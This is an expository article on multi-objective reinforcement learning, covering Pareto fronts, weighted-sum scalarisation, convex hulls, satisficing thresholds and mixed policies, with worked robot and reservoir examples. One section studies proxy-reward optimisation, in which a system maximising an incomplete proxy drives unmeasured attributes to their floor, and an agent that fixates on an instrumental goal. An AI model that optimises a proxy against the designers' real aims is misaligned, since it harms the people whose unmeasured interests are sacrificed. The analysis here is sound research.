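# Reward functions with several objectives: why many policies are acceptable, and what that does to training and explanation

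## Rewards with several parts, and what it means for a policy to be acceptable

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent pursues several goals at once, each with its own reward. The operators of a water reservoir, for example, want irrigation, flood protection and electric power from the same water. The developers of a language model want answers that are accurate, short and safe. Goals like these conflict, so one policy is rarely best on all of them. More often, several policies are acceptable, and each gives up something different. Which one the agent ends up with matters to the engineers who train it, the people whose preferences it should serve, and anyone who has to explain its choices.

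### From one reward to a vector of rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) observes a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action at each step. The environment then passes into a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that designers set up to be high when things go well. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. For a task with a natural end, such as a working shift, a plain sum is enough. For tasks without an end, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, multiply each reward by a factor γ once for every step of delay. This discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, so distant rewards count for less and the sum stays finite. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in every state. The value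 of a policy is its average return, and learning is a search for a policy whose value is as high as possible.

Researchers write such a task down as a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the multi-objective version by six items, $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the probabilities of the starting states, and the reward function. Only the reward function differs from the ordinary case. It returns a list of $d$ numbers at each step, one per objective, with $d$ at least 2. Adding up those lists over time gives the value vector of a policy $\pi$:

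$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\big[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector that follows the first action, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the one that follows the second, and so on. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the starting state and the environment's behaviour, and over any random choices the policy makes.

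*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014) describes a simple reservoir model with separate rewards for flooding and irrigation. The flooding reward is $-\max(h - 50, 0)$, where $h$ is the water level, and the irrigation reward is $-\max(50 - \varrho, 0)$, where $\varrho$ is the amount of water released to the fields. A level of 53 with a release of 44 therefore gives a reward of $(-3, -6)$. As Hayes and colleagues explain, the two objectives conflict because operators have to store water in winter and spring to irrigate later, and a fuller lake floods more easily.

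Larger models have more objectives, which may belong to different people. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu et al., 2025) models the Nile basin as a task in which the agent sets the releases from four dams every month for twenty years, a total of 240 decisions. The four rewards track the irrigation deficit in Egypt, the irrigation deficit in Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower from Ethiopia's new dam. The governments of Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia have a long dispute over the river, and each would judge the same reward vector differently.

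Developers of language models often start from a similar list but add up the rewards straight away. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common practice when training combines, say, a reward for accuracy with one for keeping within a length limit. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which concerns agents that call external tools, uses a summed reward of this kind. The model can earn up to 3 points for safe and appropriate conduct and up to 2 for correct formatting. It loses points for any turn longer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a turn of 600 tokens loses half a point. A total of 4 might then come from the safest conduct with mediocre formatting (3 + 1) or from less safe conduct with perfect formatting (2 + 2), and the total alone does not distinguish them.

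### Why several objectives leave policies unranked

With a single objective, each policy's value is one number, so all policies can be ranked from best to worst, with ties. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) treats it as well known that policies tied for best may visit different states or take different actions. The objective gives no reason to choose between them.

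This holds for a given starting point. Roijers and colleagues note that even with a single reward, one policy may do better than another from some states and worse from others. With a single reward this isn't a problem, because some policy is always best from every state, but with several objectives that is no longer guaranteed. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* that if someone picks an achievable outcome separately for each starting state, there may be no single policy of the usual kind that delivers all the picks. Roughly, this is because two starting states can lead to the same later state, and the policy cannot favour one objective there to deliver the first pick and another to deliver the second. Comparing policies therefore requires fixing the probabilities of the starting states first, as the formula for the value vector does.

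Even from a fixed start, two value vectors can disagree about which policy is better, since one may be higher on the first objective and lower on the second. The comparison that survives is Pareto dominance. A policy $\pi$ dominates another policy $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \big(\forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}\big) \wedge \big(\exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}\big)$$

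Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. With $\Pi$ for the set of all available policies,

$$PF(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{no policy } \pi' \text{ in } \Pi \text{ has } \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}$$

Usage varies a little. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) uses "Pareto set" for the policies and "front" only for their value vectors, while Hayes and colleagues use "front" for the policies too.

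Choosing one policy from the front requires information that the rewards do not contain. A utility function $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ supplies it by turning a value vector into one number, $u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})$, that measures how good the policy is for a given user. The most familiar example is a weighted sum, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Fixing $u$ restores a complete order over the policies. The user need not be able to write $u$ down. Roijers and colleagues assume that a person who picks one policy from a list has applied a utility function, if only implicitly. In their example, a new train line spoils a beautiful view, and a planner may be able to choose between two finished plans without being able to assign a number to the view.

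Researchers usually assume only one thing about $u$: if a policy dominates another, its utility must be higher. Teoh and colleagues defend a slightly weaker form of this, arguing that more reward on one objective should not make a user worse off when no other reward has fallen. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of an exception that does not rest on a very unnatural notion of reward. The assumption lets an engineer discard every dominated policy before knowing anything else about the user. It does not rule out any other policies, because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, there is a family of utility functions that satisfies it and under which every policy on the front is best for some setting of the weights.

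### A delivery robot with five policies

Suppose a delivery robot earns one reward for completed deliveries and another for safety, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that its engineers have five policies to choose from. The value vectors, for one shift, are these:

| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Safety | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | on the Pareto front |
| B | 8 | 6 | on the Pareto front |
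| C | 5 | 7.5 | on the Pareto front |
| D | 3 | 9 | on the Pareto front |
| E | 4 | 6 | B and C both dominate it |

If only deliveries counted, the policies would rank A, B, C, E, D. If only safety counted, they would rank D, C, then B and E tied, then A. When both count, dominance ranks only two of the ten pairs. B dominates E because it makes twice as many deliveries at the same level of safety, and C dominates E because it is better on both objectives. Each of the other eight pairs involves a trade-off, with one policy better on deliveries and the other better on safety. For example, moving from B to A adds two deliveries but loses four points of safety.

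No user whose utility satisfies the assumption above has a reason to choose E, but each of the other policies is the best choice for some user. Someone who cares almost entirely about deliveries will choose A, and someone who cares almost entirely about safety will choose D. A user who gives the two equal weight will choose B. A manager who wants as many deliveries as possible with a safety score of at least 7 will choose C.

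The example is simple in two ways. First, every policy gives the same result on every run, so it doesn't matter whether a user cares about the average over many runs or about each single run. Hayes and colleagues stress this distinction. In their example, a patient gets one course of treatment and has little use for a good average. Second, the front is found by comparing only these five policies. A robot that tossed a coin each morning to choose between two of them would add new value vectors, and some of those could dominate a policy in the table.

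The table also leaves out how the robot behaves. Two policies could both score (8, 6) while one keeps to main roads and the other cuts through a schoolyard. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a small example in a grid world, where a submarine balances a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. They spread the treasures over the left and right of the map so that policies next to each other on the Pareto front head in opposite directions. If one side were foreign waters, a naval operator would care a great deal which way the submarine went, but neither reward would reflect it. The designers could add an objective for this only if they had thought of it beforehand.

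### Two meanings of "acceptable"

In practice, many engineers never see the front. Hayes and colleagues write that an engineer usually combines all the objectives into one reward, trains the agent, watches what it does, and adjusts the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. They object that this process examines only a few of the possible combinations, so the policy the engineer accepts can be arbitrarily far from the best one available. They cite work on a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. A first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study compared several utility functions on the same task and found better policies.

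In that routine, "acceptable" means only that the engineer is satisfied. Two common definitions are more precise, but they are not equivalent.

One is to accept any policy whose score is close to the best. With a utility function $u$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a policy passes if

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge \max_{\pi'} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) - \varepsilon$$

At equal weights the robot's policies score 6 (A), 7 (B), 6.25 (C), 6 (D) and 5 (E). With a tolerance of 1, an acceptable policy must score at least 6, so A, B, C and D all pass. The same idea appears in the study of prediction models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the observation that many different models can perform about equally well. A Rashomon set is the collection of such models.

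The other way is to set a minimum for each objective separately. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed this for choosers of limited computing ability, who cannot work out the best option and look for a satisfactory one. His homely case is a person selling a house who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. When the pay-off is a vector, Simon counts it as satisfactory if every component reaches its own minimum $k_i$:

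$$V_i^{\pi} \ge k_i \quad \text{for all } i$$

He had in mind both a group whose members each have their own pay-off and a single person comparing two jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work, which have no common unit. If the robot must score at least 5 on each objective, only B and C are acceptable. A fails on safety, and D and E fail on deliveries.

So A is acceptable by its score but not by the minimums. A weighted sum lets ten deliveries make up for a safety score of 2, and a minimum doesn't. But scoring above a minimum earns no extra credit, so B and C are equally satisfactory under the minimums even though B scores 0.75 higher at equal weights. Neither test is equivalent to being on the Pareto front. A and D are on the front but fail the minimum of 5, while E is off it and would pass if the minimum were 4.

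The two approaches can be combined. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a Rashomon set in which a model has to come within a tolerance of the best value on each metric, not on a combined score. The minimum for each objective then depends on the best value any policy achieves on that objective. For the robot, the best values are 10 deliveries (from A) and 9 for safety (from D). A tolerance of 1 on each objective admits no policy, because only A makes at least 9 deliveries and only D scores at least 8 for safety. The same tolerance on the combined score admits four policies. A tolerance of 3 on each objective sets minimums of 7 deliveries and 6 for safety, which only B meets.

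Simon considered what happens when a set of minimums admits no option or several. If nothing passes, the chooser's aspiration level, his term for the minimum, tends to fall until something does, or the chooser looks for more options. If satisfactory options are easy to find, the level tends to rise. Raising the robot's minimum from 5 to 6 on each objective would leave only B, and raising it to 7 would leave nothing. When several options pass, Simon supposes that people take the first one they find. An engineer who tests C before B with a minimum of 5 will stop at C, so the choice between the two depends on the order of testing.

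## Why several policies come out nearly equally good

An engineer who accepts the first policy that meets a threshold is usually choosing one of several that would meet it. This is partly because of the task, since more objectives and sharper conflict between them leave more policies undominated. It also depends on how much slack people allow, what they average over, which objectives they never measure, and when they stop searching.

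### The front grows with the number of objectives

Each added objective makes it harder for one policy to dominate another, because the dominating policy must be at least as good on that objective too. Random points give a rough idea of how fast the set of undominated policies grows. Suppose $n$ policies have value vectors whose entries are independent, so that a policy's score on one objective carries no information about its score on another. Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978) studied how many of the $n$ policies remain undominated on average in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*.

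The average can be built up one objective at a time. Rank the policies on the first objective, best first. Only the $k-1$ policies above it can dominate the policy in place $k$, and one of them does so if it also wins on every other objective. On those other objectives the policy in place $k$ is a typical member of the first $k$. Its chance of surviving is therefore the average number of undominated points among $k$, counted with one objective fewer, divided by $k$. With $M_d(n)$ for the average number among $n$ points and $d$ objectives,

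$$M_1(n) = 1, \qquad M_d(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{M_{d-1}(k)}{k}$$

If $n$ policies are ranked at random and independently on each of two objectives, the expected number that no other policy beats on both is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}$, or about 7.5 when $n$ is 1,000. For the same $n$, the number that no other policy beats on every objective rises to about 29 with three objectives, 76 with four and 157 with five.

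With enough objectives, dominance stops ruling anything out. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) puts the threshold at about $2.885 \ln n$ objectives for $n$ random points. Well above it, a large sample almost certainly contains no dominated point. One random point beats another on all $d$ objectives with probability $2^{-d}$, and there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so on average one point dominates the other in $n(n-1)/2^d$ pairs. With 1,000 points and 20 objectives, that is about one pair. Real decisions can involve nearly as many objectives. Hayes and colleagues cite work that lists some seventeen for the purchase of a single military tank. Among 1,000 tank designs with independent scores on seventeen objectives, dominance would eliminate fewer than eight on average.

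Real objectives are rarely independent. If two of them tend to rise together, the front shrinks, and if they rank all policies alike, one policy is best on both. If they conflict, the front grows. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) considers points spread evenly over a simplex, the region where non-negative scores add up to at most 1, so a high score on one objective limits the others. It counts "Pareto records", points that no earlier point in the sequence dominates, and finds that their number grows like $n^{1-1/d}$, faster than any power of $\ln n$. The same method works for points that no other point in the whole set dominates. With two objectives, a point whose scores sum to $s$ is undominated if no other point falls in the small triangle beyond it, which has a share $(1-s)^2$ of the total area. Averaging over all positions gives roughly $\sqrt{\pi n} - 1$ undominated points,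 or 55 out of 1,000, compared with 7.5 for independent scores.

The delivery robot example shows the same effect on a small scale. If five policies had independent scores on two objectives, about 2.3 of them would be on the front on average. Four of the robot's five policies are on it, because the policies that deliver more are mostly less safe.

Trained policies aren't random draws, so these figures indicate a trend but can't predict the size of any particular front. The trend matches experience in the field. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) write that the set of solutions grows drastically with the number of objectives, until it is too large for anyone to practically take in. But an undominated policy isn't necessarily good for every user. A and D are both on the robot's front, and a user with firm views about safety would find A terrible. Whether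 policies on the front are nearly equally good depends on the utility function and on how much slack the user allows.

### A little slack admits a wide range

At equal weights, B has the highest score of the robot's policies, 7, and a tolerance of 0.5 admits only B. A tolerance of 0.75 adds C, and a tolerance of 1 adds both A and D. Raising the tolerance from 0.75 to 1 greatly widens the range of possible safety scores, from between 6 and 7.5 to between 2 and 9. A tolerance of 2 also admits E, even though another policy dominates it.

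The acceptable set is larger than the table shows, because a policy may be random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and follows A on heads and B on tails. This policy averages 9 deliveries and a safety score of 4, which comes to 6.5 at equal weights, so it passes even at a tolerance of 0.5. Any mixture that uses A less often also passes. At any tolerance above zero, infinitely many mixtures pass.

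Curved fronts also make several policies nearly equally good. Imagine a different robot whose engineers can tune it continuously, so that its best value vectors trace a quarter circle of radius 10. At equal weights, the best policy gets 7.07 on both objectives and scores 7.07. A policy with 8 on one objective and 6 on the other scores 7, only 1% lower. An engineer who accepts that loss can therefore get about 13% more, or 15% less, of either objective than the best policy gives. The score is nearly flat around its maximum because the loss there grows with the square of the distance from the best policy, so cutting the tolerance to a quarter only halves the range of acceptable policies.

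Engineers cannot always choose how much slack to allow. They estimate scores from a limited number of runs, so they have no basis for ranking two policies whose scores differ by less than the error in those estimates.

### Different behaviour behind the same averages

Policies with the same value vector can still behave differently, like the robot on the main road and the one in the schoolyard. They can also differ in risk, because a value vector contains only averages of totals. Osika and colleagues mention two water-management policies with similar expected returns and drastically different disaster risk. For example, one reservoir policy might cause minor flooding every year and lose 1 point each time, while another causes no flooding for 99 years and then a catastrophe that loses 100 points. Over the century both lose an average of 1 point a year, so no weights on the averages can separate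 them, although people who live beside the reservoir could tell them apart.

*CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to collect such alternatives in tasks with a single reward. One test case is a standard exercise in which an agent has to walk past a cliff to reach a goal. The classic learning methods Q-learning and SARSA both solve it, but Q-learning keeps close to the edge, while SARSA takes a longer and safer path. Most training methods converge on one policy. CAMEO repeatedly makes a random change to the weights of a small neural network, runs the old and new versions, and keeps the new one with a probability that depends on how their results compare. This produces a long chain of different policies.

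The first version failed on the cliff and on a similar grid world. The agent lost 1 point for every step wherever it went, so it could not improve until it reached the goal by chance, and it got stuck repeating one action. After the researchers added a bonus for paths that a second network failed to predict, the method solved both tasks. Across 100 successful policies, the shortest routes were the most common, but the agents took other routes often enough to count as different behaviour.

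The paper calls these policies optimal, but if every step loses a point, detours reduce the reward, so many of the policies must be slightly worse than the best. They are better evidence that policies can be nearly equally good than that they can tie exactly. Some networks with different weights also behaved identically, which is a separate problem for anyone who wants to explain them.

### Objectives that nobody measured

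If the designers in the reservoir example added a reward for avoiding disasters, the policies' scores would reflect the catastrophe. But every list of objectives leaves something out, and policies that tie on every listed objective can still differ greatly on outcomes the list doesn't cover.

Near-ties are fragile for the same reason. Suppose the people along the robot's route care about noise as much as they care about each of the other two objectives, but nobody has measured it. B's two scores add up to 14 and C's to 12.5. If C is more than 1.5 points quieter than B on the same ten-point scale, C is the better policy, but the engineers can't learn this from the table.

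When policies tie, the unmeasured objective is left to chance, but optimisation can make the result worse than chance would. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows this with a simple model. A state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and her utility $U$ rises with each. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the function $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can get.

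If the process settles at some final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

That may or may not be harmful. The main theorem gives a condition under which it is: for every utility level $u$, the set

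$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. When the condition holds, choose any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes and leaves out at least one, and choose any utility level, however low. If the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to that level or below. When the condition fails, some proxy and some path escape this result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds, under some technical assumptions, when each attribute brings less and less extra utility per unit of resource as it grows.

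One example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In a simulation of this system, the designer's true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the proxy contains, the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

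The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), was positive overall but records a concern about how far the results apply to current settings. The philosopher Sven Neth makes two more specific objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. First, the theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and it might not be. He takes two goods, $x$ and $y$, with the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, a floor of zero for each, and true utility $x + y$. Maximising $x$ alone leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 for someone who began with 3 of each good, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who began with 2 of each. Second, compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, though proxies can surely fail even when utility has one.

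Neth's replacement condition, which he calls Actual Balance, is easier to check against a real case. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. In his example, it holds from a starting state of 3 and 3 but not from 2 and 2. Given Actual Balance, the one-step argument about floors shows that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The result is limited because it doesn't establish when the harm will occur. This version still seems more useful, because checking it only requires judging whether the neglected feature matters enough that losing it would outweigh the gains.

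A proxy can also go wrong even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give a little credit to an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards what the designer wants. In its main example, the final goal carries a large reward $M$, but pursuing it commits the agent to a long time in a state that earns little. Staying at the instrumental goal earns $M/20$ on average, which is more than pursuing the final goal earns, so an agent that maximises the reward stays there. Like Neth's paper, this one is theoretical. For experiments, Neth cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained models against a simplified reward model and found similar curves, in which true performance rose at first and then fell.

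Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant, or regularly revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Neth replies that both remedies require knowledge of the features people couldn't measure. Using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them, as multi-objective methods do, helps with the features that somebody can measure but doesn't protect the others. Neth more modestly advises optimising while things seem to be getting better overall and stopping when they get worse.

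### Search that stops at the first acceptable result

If Neth is right, stopping early can protect objectives that nobody measured, but it lowers the average score on the measured ones. Suppose the robot's engineers accept any policy that scores at least 6 at equal weights, test the five policies in random order, and stop at the first success. They have a one in four chance of finding B, and their average score is about 6.3 instead of 7. Raising the threshold to 6.25 gives them an even chance of finding B and an average of about 6.6. They also have to set the threshold as a number in advance, because they can't apply a rule like "within 1 of the best" until they have found the best policy.

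Hand-tuning a reward is a search of this kind. In the routine that Hayes and colleagues describe, an engineer tuning the reward for a reservoir might set a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power produced at each step, and a smaller penalty for each step on which farmers get too little water. The effects of later adjustments are hard to predict because the outcome need not change in proportion to the reward. Doubling the reward for power, for example, may not double the power produced. With each adjustment, the engineer also decides how much flooding to accept for a given amount of electricity, a decision that Hayes and colleagues think belongs to the government and not to its engineers.

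The wet clutch is their example of what this can miss. A piston closes the clutch. Moving the piston fast engages the clutch quickly but with a jerk that may damage the equipment, while moving it slowly makes the engagement smooth but late. An overview of *learning strategies for wet clutch control* compares five approaches on a test bench, three that use a model of the clutch and two that don't, and reports good engagement from all of them once learning has converged. They differed in learning speed, and the two without a model took too long to be useful except for calibration beforehand.

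Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) used reinforcement learning to train a policy on an approximate model of the clutch, where mistakes are quick and harmless, before applying it to the real one. Their reward was a single number with discounting, which, as Hayes and colleagues note, covered speed and smoothness only implicitly. A discount factor makes a late reward worth less, so an agent can learn to be fast without a separate objective for speed. But the balance between speed and smoothness then depends on the discount factor, which may not have been chosen for that purpose.

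A year later, in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) tested several rules for combining the clutch's objectives into one score. According to Hayes and colleagues, they also varied the settings of those rules, and the better policies came from that comparison. The acceptable results of 2012 therefore didn't mean that the search was finished, though two studies of one machine can't establish how often engineers settle for a policy that could be improved. Searching further required more rounds of training, and an engineer with a working clutch has little reason to run them.

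## Weighted sums: which policies they select and which they miss

A simple way to search beyond the first acceptable policy is to score policies by a weighted sum of the objectives and vary the weights. Weighted sums are by far the most popular rule for combining objectives in multi-objective decision problems, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). They turn the task back into ordinary reinforcement learning, but they can miss some policies on the Pareto front, however many weights an engineer tries.

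### From several rewards to one

A weighted sum gives each objective $i$ a weight $w_i$ and scores a policy by

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = w_1V_1^{\pi} + \cdots + w_dV_d^{\pi}$$

The weights add up to 1 only by convention. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

Because a return is a sum, an engineer can apply the weights to the totals or to each step's rewards and get the same answer. She can therefore replace the reward vector at every step with one number and run any standard algorithm. As Roijers and colleagues explain, at least one of the best policies is then deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. The best policies are also the same whether the user cares about average results or about each single run.

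In some tasks the weights have an obvious meaning. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine, where each objective is the expected number of kilos of one mineral. If the weights are proportional to the day's prices, the weighted sum measures what the output is worth. Safety has no market price, so the delivery robot's engineers have to choose its weight themselves.

### Small changes that do nothing, and small changes that do a lot

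Let $w$ be the weight on deliveries and $1-w$ the weight on safety. The robot's policies score $2+8w$ (A), $6+2w$ (B), $7.5-2.5w$ (C), $9-6w$ (D) and $6-2w$ (E). D and B tie when $9-6w = 6+2w$, which gives $w = 3/8$. B and A tie at $w = 2/3$.

| Weight on deliveries | Best policy | Deliveries | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 3/8 | D | 3 | 9 |
| between 3/8 and 2/3 | B | 8 | 6 |
| above 2/3 | A | 10 | 2 |

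Within each interval, changing the weight does not change which policy is selected. Raising $w$ from 0.40 to 0.65 would nearly triple the value of a delivery relative to a point of safety, but the robot would still follow B. Raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 would cut safety from 6 to 2. This may be one reason changing the weights sometimes has little visible effect in training.

An engineer who monitored only the best score would not notice the jump from A to B, even though safety falls by two-thirds. At $w = 2/3$, both policies score 7.33, so the best score is continuous there, although its slope changes from 2 to 8. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, the best weighted score is a convex function of the weights, made up of straight pieces.

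### Weights are exchange rates

A weight sets how much one unit of an objective is worth, not the objective's share of the outcome, so equal weights need not give balanced results. For the robot, one more delivery is worth $w/(1-w)$ points of safety. Moving from D to B gains five deliveries and loses three points of safety, or 0.6 points per delivery, so it raises the weighted sum only if $w/(1-w)$ is above 0.6, which means $w$ is above 3/8. Moving from B to A loses two points per delivery, so it raises the sum only if $w$ is above 2/3. These thresholds depend on which policies are available, and the user's values determine only whether her $w$ is above or below each one.

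Exchange rates also depend on units. If the engineers start reporting safety on a scale from 0 to 100, B's score of 6 becomes 60. At equal weights the policies now score 15 (A), 34 (B), 40 (C) and 46.5 (D), so the best policy changes from B to D, although neither the robot nor anyone's values have changed. The boundaries move to 6/7 and 20/21, so A is best only if deliveries have more than about 95% of the weight. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. Changing an objective's units doesn't affect the Pareto front, because it never changes which policies dominate which.

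Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 makes the comparison between policies depend on which ones the engineers include, because those policies set each objective's range. Over the robot's five policies, both objectives span 7 points, so rescaling doesn't change the ranking and B wins at equal weights. If the engineers drop A, which would not have won anyway, deliveries span 5 points and safety spans 3, so B and D tie after rescaling.

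### The convex hull and the policies it leaves out

The policies that are best for at least one set of weights form the convex hull:

$$CH(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{for some } \mathbf{w},\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi\}$$

This hull is narrower than the geometric convex hull, which would also include the worst corners of the set. A convex coverage set is a subset of the hull that still contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. When the robot's five fixed policies are the only options, the hull and the coverage set both consist of A, B and D.

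The convex hull and a convex coverage set can differ when policies tie. If the main-road and schoolyard versions of B have the same value vector, the hull contains both, but a convex coverage set needs only one. An algorithm that looks for the smallest such set may discard the main-road version, because its two scores are no better than the schoolyard version's.

C is on the Pareto front but not in the hull. It beats D only when $w$ is above 3/7 and beats B only when $w$ is below 1/3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so C is an unsupported policy. At $w = 3/8$ it scores 6.56, while B and D both score 6.75, so a tolerance of 0.2 would admit it.

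A small error in the estimated scores can change whether a policy appears to be supported. If C's safety score were 8 instead of 7.5, C would be the best policy for weights between 1/3 and 0.4.

An unsupported policy can still be reasonable. In the mining example, Roijers and colleagues imagine one site for each of two minerals and a third site with some of both. Suppose the single-mineral sites yield 10 tonnes each and the third yields 4 tonnes of each mineral. At any prices, one of the single-mineral sites earns more than the third. The owner may still prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. Her preference is coherent, but no weighted sum can represent it.

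### Mixing policies

C is undominated only if the robot has to follow one of the fixed policies every day. Suppose instead that the engineers choose at random each morning, with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of D. The averages are

$$0.4\,(8,\,6) + 0.6\,(3,\,9) = (5,\ 7.8)$$

This mixture matches C on deliveries and beats it on safety. Any mixture that uses B on 40% to 50% of mornings also dominates C.

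Roijers and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with discounted rewards and credit the result to work from 2009. If mixtures are allowed and only average returns matter, a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough to build the whole Pareto front. Mixing neighbouring policies fills in the straight lines between them, or flat faces when there are more objectives, and for any policy below that surface some mixture is better. No policy can lie above the surface, because it would beat every member of the coverage set under some weights, and the set contains a best policy for every choice of weights. The mixed policies have to be neighbours. An even mixture of A and D, which are not neighbours, averages (6.5, 5.5), which is worse than B on both objectives.

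This greatly reduces what engineers need to compute. Once mixtures are allowed, the robot's front contains infinitely many policies, but engineers can produce all of them by mixing A, B and D. Roijers and colleagues conclude that engineers need to compute a full set of Pareto-optimal policies only when they want several policies to choose from, the user's utility may not be a weighted sum, and randomness is forbidden.

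There are sometimes good reasons to forbid randomness. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice between medicines, and Roijers and colleagues say that choosing a clinical treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. For a reservoir, Hayes and colleagues would exclude any policy that might open the gates and drain all the water towards a nearby town, however good its other outcomes. Averages can also mislead in less dramatic cases, such as the 40/60 mixture. Its safety is only 6 on two shifts in five, so someone who needs at least 7 on every shift would still choose C.

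An agent can sometimes get the benefit of mixing policies without randomness by switching between them on a fixed schedule. The robot could follow B on two days out of every five and D on the other three. Roijers and colleagues give a formal example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, developed two algorithms that learn policies whose behaviour changes over time, and report substantial improvements over fixed deterministic policies. A schedule like the robot's removes the randomness, but some days still have a safety score of 6.

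### Why weights still tend to find only the corners

A policy can also randomise at each step, instead of once at the start. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions and no fixed end, the achievable value vectors of such policies form a convex set: if two are achievable, so is every point on the line between them. Every policy on the front is therefore among the best for some weights, although researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set had dents that weighted sums could not reach. Weighted sums miss C only because the engineers restricted the robot to a few fixed policies.

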